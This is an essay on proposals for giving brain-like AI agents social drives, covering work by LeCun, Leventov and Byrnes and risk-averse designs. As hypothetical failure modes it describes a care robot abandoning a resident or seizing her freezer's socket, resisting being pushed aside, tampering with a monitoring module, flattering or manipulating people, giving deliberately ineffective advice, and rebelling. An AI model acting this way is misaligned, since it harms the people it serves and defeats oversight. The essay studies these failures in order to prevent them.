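Suppose the resident has had bad news and asks the robot to sit with her, but its battery is low. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Hunger | Social cost | Total | Total with social cost doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with her | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Go and recharge | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The robot leaves her unless the engineers double the weight on the social cost. A cost for boredom would give the robot another reason to leave, and a cost for damage would give it a reason to resist if she tried to push it aside. In a passage quoted in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Byrnes writes that such an AI would feel "torn" between its own goals and people's, and that we have no strong reason to expect the social drives to win.

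Weights that work on ordinary evenings may fail when the robot finds a new option. If the robot could reduce its hunger cost by 3.5 every evening by taking over the socket that powers the resident's freezer, it would save 105 over a month. The spoiled food might have a social cost of only 20, and the robot would still take the socket if that were doubled to 40.

Engineers could leave out a hunger drive, since a robot has to recharge to keep helping people. But the critic would first have to learn that an empty battery leads to neglect, whereas a built-in hunger drive would work from the start.

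Leventov sees some value in the conflict between selfish and social motives. He argues that people face it all the time, and that a totally obedient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands. That danger is a reason for the robot to refuse some orders, but a drive to keep its battery full wouldn't help it recognise which orders to refuse.

### Hard-wired empathy and submission

LeCun still thinks engineers can build in the right drives. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct" towards people (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. He called hard-wired objectives and guardrails "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans" (TechSpot, *Godfathers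 of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*). He named submission to humans and empathy as guardrails. He also wanted many simple rules, such as one against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*).

Hinton and LeCun agree less than LeCun's reply suggests, because Hinton had argued that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work. Submission and empathy can also conflict. If the resident is in severe pain and forbids the robot to call a doctor, empathy would lead the robot to disobey. The rule about the knife is much easier to build than empathy, since an engineer can write it in terms of distance and speed. Empathy needs a detector for other people's feelings, which would have all the faults of the detectors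 described so far.

LeCun points out that evolution hard-wired parents to look after their young. As a side effect, he says, humans and many other species also protect helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. This shows that a built-in drive can produce real care, but also that its targets may not match its purpose. A robot with such a drive might care for dolls, or fail to care for a man whose illness has left his face expressionless.

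### Monitoring the balance of drives

Leventov proposed a module called the Altruism Controller to monitor the mixture of social costs and the robot's own costs. It would record how much each usually contributes to the robot's plans in different situations and at different levels of planning. For example, saving power normally matters most when the robot plans an arm movement, but people's happiness should normally matter most when it plans a whole day among them. If a plan for the day depended unusually heavily on the robot's own costs, the controller would trigger new planning at a higher level or have the configurator readjust the module that proposes plans.

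Suppose social costs usually account for 70% of the advantage of the robot's chosen plan for an evening, but only 5% of the advantage of taking over the freezer's socket. The controller would detect the difference and make the robot reconsider. But it would not stop the doctored-video plan, because nearly all of that plan's advantage comes from the rating model's mistaken score, which counts as a social cost. The controller would therefore treat the plan as exceptionally altruistic. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail unexpectedly and that the robot might tamper with it.

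He also suggested giving the critic separate components for ethics, the theory of knowledge, psychology, physics and other disciplines. Each would judge whether a plan met its discipline's standards. He acknowledged that people disagree about those standards, and he wasn't sure a network could learn them from labelled examples.

Byrnes replied by supposing that only Alice's opinion matters, and that she thinks she knows what good philosophy or good game theory looks like in a plan. Even then, he "still would have no idea what code to write". Engineers could train a network on Alice's ratings, but it would be another rating model, and the planner would search for that model's mistakes too.

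### An exemplary actor

Leventov (2023) answered with a more concrete procedure in *Aligning an H-JEPA agent*. It starts with a very capable language model (he had in mind the future GPT-5 or GPT-6) and a set of approved textbooks. The model writes a plan for a situation, then criticises and revises the plan using the textbook on rationality, then the one on the theory of knowledge, then physics, and so on for many rounds, until the plan stops changing.

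This "exemplary actor" can write plans for any number of imaginary situations, and those plans become training data for an agent like LeCun's. The agent learns to produce a plan in latent states, to put a plan into words with a justification, and to turn a written plan back into latent states. Leventov would train it with GFlowNets, networks that learn to generate each option with a probability proportional to its reward. The reward R and the cost E are related by

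R(x) ∝ e^(−E(x))

which is also how the maximum-entropy model relates cost to probability. Nobody has to write E down, because the example plans imply it. At the levels of planning where the agent uses these networks, Leventov drops LeCun's cost module altogether.

He also abandoned his Altruism Controller, which he now called "unprincipled", because ethical reasoning doesn't divide neatly into a selfish part and a social part. Adding costs can also rule out self-sacrifice, since no benefit to other people can justify the agent's own destruction if that destruction has an infinite cost. He proposed replacing the controller with a watchdog that makes the agent reconsider when a plan is more likely to fail than is usual for that kind of situation.

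The procedure meets Byrnes's request for something a programmer could write, but it moves the problem to the language model, which replaces the human demonstrator. Leventov lists several difficulties. The model's plans might follow alien ways of reasoning that its explanations don't reveal. The agent might learn to give good-sounding explanations for bad plans, which he hopes to prevent by using the model's early drafts as examples of what to avoid. Training might also cost orders of magnitude more than training the language model did. Anyone with a language model good enough for this job could ask it for plans directly, so the scheme is worthwhile only if such models can be made trustworthy but need better contact with the physical world, a combination Leventov considers unlikely.

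### Sympathy, approval and their opposites

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the human brain into a part that learns from experience, which includes the cortex, and a part that the genes largely specify, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes compares the second part, which supplies innate drives, to the reward function in reinforcement learning. He proposes that a single circuit in the second part produces much of human compassion and spite, and much of our concern for status and rules.

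*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) divides that circuit's output into four kinds of reward. The kind a person gets depends on whether she regards someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about her.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to think well of me |
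| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

The strength of the reaction also depends on how important the other person seems, which Byrnes links to a brief rise in bodily arousal. A simplified formula for the reward is

r = f × a × v

where f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, a is the arousal, and v is how good or bad the other person seems to feel. If a resident's pain has v = −6, then a carer who likes her (f = 1) and takes her seriously (a = 0.5) gets a reward of −3. A carer who hardly notices her (a = 0.05) gets −0.3, and one who has come to see her as an enemy (f = −1, a = 0.5) gets +3.

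Byrnes would leave schadenfreude and provocation out of an AI, most simply by keeping f positive. He doesn't think an AI needs spite to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for their victims is enough. But he isn't certain the circuit would work without spite. People seem to understand others' feelings partly by briefly simulating them, and an AI that lacked a major emotion might simulate them badly.

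### The spider out of sight

A reward for a friend's happiness has to work when the friend is in another room. Byrnes uses spiders to illustrate why this is difficult. Genes can build a detector that makes the sight of a big spider unpleasant, but they can't build one for a spider that someone merely knows is nearby. If the detector were the only trigger for the unpleasant feeling, a person could close her eyes and feel better. She might stay uneasy for a while, because thinking about the spider would remind her of seeing one, but she would soon learn from experience that spiders are harmless when her eyes are shut.

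He thinks the brain solves this with a predictor placed before the reward:

1. The detector responds when a spider is in view.
2. The predictor takes the person's current thoughts as input and learns to anticipate the detector's response.
3. When she thinks of a spider she can't see, the predictor responds anyway and triggers a real negative reward.

Closing her eyes no longer helps, and she keeps avoiding spiders she can't see. Byrnes proposes a similar predictor for the signal that she is thinking about another person, so that thinking about the distress of a friend who is far away can be painful.

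Suppose the resident is crying in her bedroom, and the robot's cost is 5 while she is on camera. If the robot closes the door, a cost based on the camera image falls to zero, and the critic gradually learns that closing the door is harmless. A predictor that takes the latent state as input would keep the cost high, because the latent state still represents her crying. If the predictor's output were 4, closing the door would lower the cost by only 1.

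The predictor must not learn while the door is closed, or it will learn from the lack of a signal from the detector that unseen crying is harmless. Choosing which updates to block is fairly simple in this case, since engineers could let the predictor learn only when a person is in view.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

This kind of predictor makes the reward depend on what the agent thinks as well as what it does. *Reward Function Design* describes this as feeding the results of a rudimentary form of interpretability (the study of what a network's internal states represent) into the reward. The robot that dropped a tablet behind the fridge would then incur a cost for believing that the resident had missed her medicine, even if nobody found the tablet. This is an advantage over the "behaviorist" rewards that Byrnes criticises.

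Byrnes illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Every day a supernatural being called Omega offers him a button, and nobody will ever know whether he presses it. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien he could never meet and save 100,000 people from HIV. He presses it. The offers get steadily worse, and by the tenth day, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses. An AI whose reward ignored its beliefs would learn from each secret offence that secret offences are rewarding. Byrnes's reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy, and secrecy does not change that belief.

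But an agent can also increase a belief-based reward by changing what it believes or pays attention to. *Social drives 1* lists five ways people escape sympathy. They look away, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, see him as an enemy, decide that he is unimportant, or convince themselves that he is fine. In a comment on *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes compares this to how people respond to litter in a park. Someone bothered by one piece might pick it up, but someone facing a dumpster's worth would walk to another part of the park. Stronger sympathy could therefore make an agent more inclined to avoid people who are suffering.

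Engineers can use a defence that evolution didn't, which is to train the world model on prediction error alone, as the robot-arm system MPAIL2 does. The reward then can't directly distort the agent's beliefs, but the robot could still avoid finding out how the resident was by staying out of the bedroom.

Byrnes thinks people pay attention to suffering partly because anxiety forces them to, partly because they have a general drive to think about others, and partly because they enjoy imagining that others see them as compassionate. Imagined approval of this kind produces pride, and he suspects that some people think about how they appear to others 10,000 times a day. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud whenever she wears them, even when she is alone.

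Approval also restrains sympathy. An agent with sympathy alone would favour slipping antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks, or strapping everyone to a heroin drip. Most people would be ashamed to do either. Pride concerns how a person behaves along the way, so a good result doesn't justify every way of reaching it. Byrnes makes a similar distinction between wanting people to remain in control and wanting them to end up in control. If a robot's cost function counted only whether the resident was in control at the end of the afternoon, the robot could lock her in her room at noon and let her out at six without penalty.

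### The plan of July 2026

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers how to give these drives to an AI that learns as the human brain does. Byrnes assumes that such an AI already exists, that it is powerful and indifferent to people, and that attempts to stop its development have failed. To give it these drives, its designers would need to do three things.

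Designers would have to identify the agent's concepts of human emotions. Byrnes leans towards letting the agent watch a lot of video, then searching its network for the concepts it has formed and labelling them. This resembles the small classifier suggested under his essay on LeCun. He says nobody has a complete working model of human emotions to guide the labelling.

The AI would also have to use those concepts when it encounters people. Detectors for faces and voices could direct its attention to them, and paying attention could earn some reward. Finally, the resulting thoughts would have to trigger sympathy and approval. Videos can train sympathy, but approval requires conversation with live people who react to the AI. The designers could choose whose approval counts.

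An AI that wants one person's approval may learn to flatter that person. Byrnes therefore prefers a route to pride that starts from what the AI itself likes. He gives the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may do so because people he admires love wine, or he may love wine first, come to admire others who do, and then take pride in being like them. Similarly, an AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire honest, clear thinkers and take pride in honesty. Byrnes believes he became scrupulous about honesty this way himself.

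He would have this AI, a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", work out how people could protect themselves from dangerous AI and discuss the options with them. This is his favourite plan, though he writes that he hates it and expects it to fail. Even if the AI reached the right conclusions, people might not believe it.

Byrnes spends much of the notes on an argument between an imagined optimist and pessimist. The pessimist says that people behave well partly because someone might catch them, and a superintelligent AI could make getting caught practically impossible. The optimist answers that people also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, whose opinion they can't manipulate. Byrnes concludes that some pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set it up the right way.

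The pessimist also expects sympathy to prevail in the long run, perhaps by gradually changing social norms until people accept a world of drugged bliss. The optimist replies that extremely strong sympathy would make the AI force bliss on everyone and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful without overwhelming everything else. This argument is weak, because any sympathy strong enough to have an effect might also be strong enough to do harm. Byrnes has the pessimist call it "not an airtight argument", and nobody knows what the right strength would be.

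Byrnes also now thinks he overstated the connection between an agent's kindness and limits on how far its desires keep changing. Kindness comes from a reward that responds to the right belief, and limits alone produce things like phobias. If designers have to choose, he would mostly let the desires keep updating, as human desires do, and rely on the AI's foresight to protect the values it cares about.

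Readers questioned several parts of the theory. One doubted that designers could keep friendship and remove enmity, because the same processes probably produce both. That reader also warned that an AI's concern could fade with distance, so that it cares intensely about one nation and hardly at all about the rest.

Another reader, commenting on *Social drives 2*, asked how approval could explain why people punish those who break rules, since punishing a liar shows that you value honesty only if people already connect punishment with disapproval. Byrnes replied that the habit could begin with ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and her sister wants sushi, Alice may start treating her sister as an enemy, and onlookers learn what such anger means. Other people can then display anger to win approval. This explanation relies on the half of the circuit that Byrnes would remove. An AI without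 that half might therefore follow rules but have little inclination to enforce them, which might be an improvement for a home-care robot.

### Do safe motives have to be human?

Byrnes himself says it would be surprising if the best plan turned out to be a copy of human biology. A commenter on the July notes proposed a motive that hardly anyone has, an extreme dislike of risk, citing *Risk-Averse AIs* by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. The idea is to train an AI so that a modest, certain payment satisfies it almost completely, whatever else it wants. One standard formula for such preferences is

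u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/b)

where x is the amount the AI receives and b sets how quickly it is satisfied. If b is $100, a certain $500 is worth 0.993, and owning the whole universe is worth 1. A rebellion with a 99% chance of winning the universe and a 1% chance of getting nothing is worth 0.99, so the AI takes the $500. If people paid only 98% of the time, cooperating would be worth 0.973 and the AI would rebel.

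This approach doesn't require the AI to care about anybody, and it might work even if the AI's other goals were wrong. Byrnes objected that it fails for the task he considers most urgent, protecting the world from other dangerous AIs. An AI that values a guaranteed $500 might earn it by giving people advice that sounds good but doesn't work. In his simplified case, rebellion succeeds half the time, and both a failed rebellion and rejected advice end in catastrophe. The AI would then prefer rebellion to honest advice unless people were more than 50% likely to accept it.

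The commenter called this a flaw but thought people could avoid it by letting the AI act without approval. Byrnes answered that such an AI could take whatever it wanted, so nobody's payments would matter to it. The disagreement depends on how often people would accept good advice they didn't understand. Byrnes's objection is much weaker for a robot that tidies kitchens, because people can check the results.

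He is also sceptical of making an AI that wants to help people with whatever they are doing. He expects it to flatter them if it wants their approval now, and to manipulate them if it wants their approval eventually. MONA and safety filters rely on limits instead of good motives, and an engineer could combine them with any of these drives.

### The evidence from people

Humans are learning systems that can acquire concern for others and keep it for life. Some of that concern can be trained. Psychologists at the University of Southern California found that people came to care more about someone whose joy had coincided with their own rewards. The effect was subtle but lasted after the rewards stopped. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that a desire disappears once it no longer predicts reward. His claim is compatible with the finding if the concern would have faded later, or if an innate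 drive took over once the other person had come to seem like a friend. An engineer training a robot this way would need to know which explanation is correct.

The human example also comes from conditions unlike an AI's. People grow up slowly among others of similar power, and many behave badly once nobody can stop them. Byrnes's optimist points to Lee Kuan Yew, who the optimist thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. We can't judge from one such leader how often power corrupts, and no human has had as much power as Byrnes expects a superintelligent AI to have.

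Engineers also can't copy the circuit from the brain. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, the groups of neurons he thinks mark people as friends or enemies are "not yet known to science". He infers them partly by analogy with hunger. The hypothalamus has one group of cells that is active when an animal is hungry and another that is active when it is full, and each suppresses the other. His July notes are theoretical and report no trial of the scheme in an artificial agent. McDuff and Kapoor's cars had one part of the scheme, a predictor of human reactions in the reward, but its input was the view of the road and didn't include beliefs about anyone's feelings.

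Byrnes plans to study why people's personalities differ, since a designer would need to know which settings of the drives produce an honest adviser rather than a flatterer. A commenter who had looked into the subject warned him that research linking personality to genes or the brain is so sparse and scattered that he might have to start almost from scratch.
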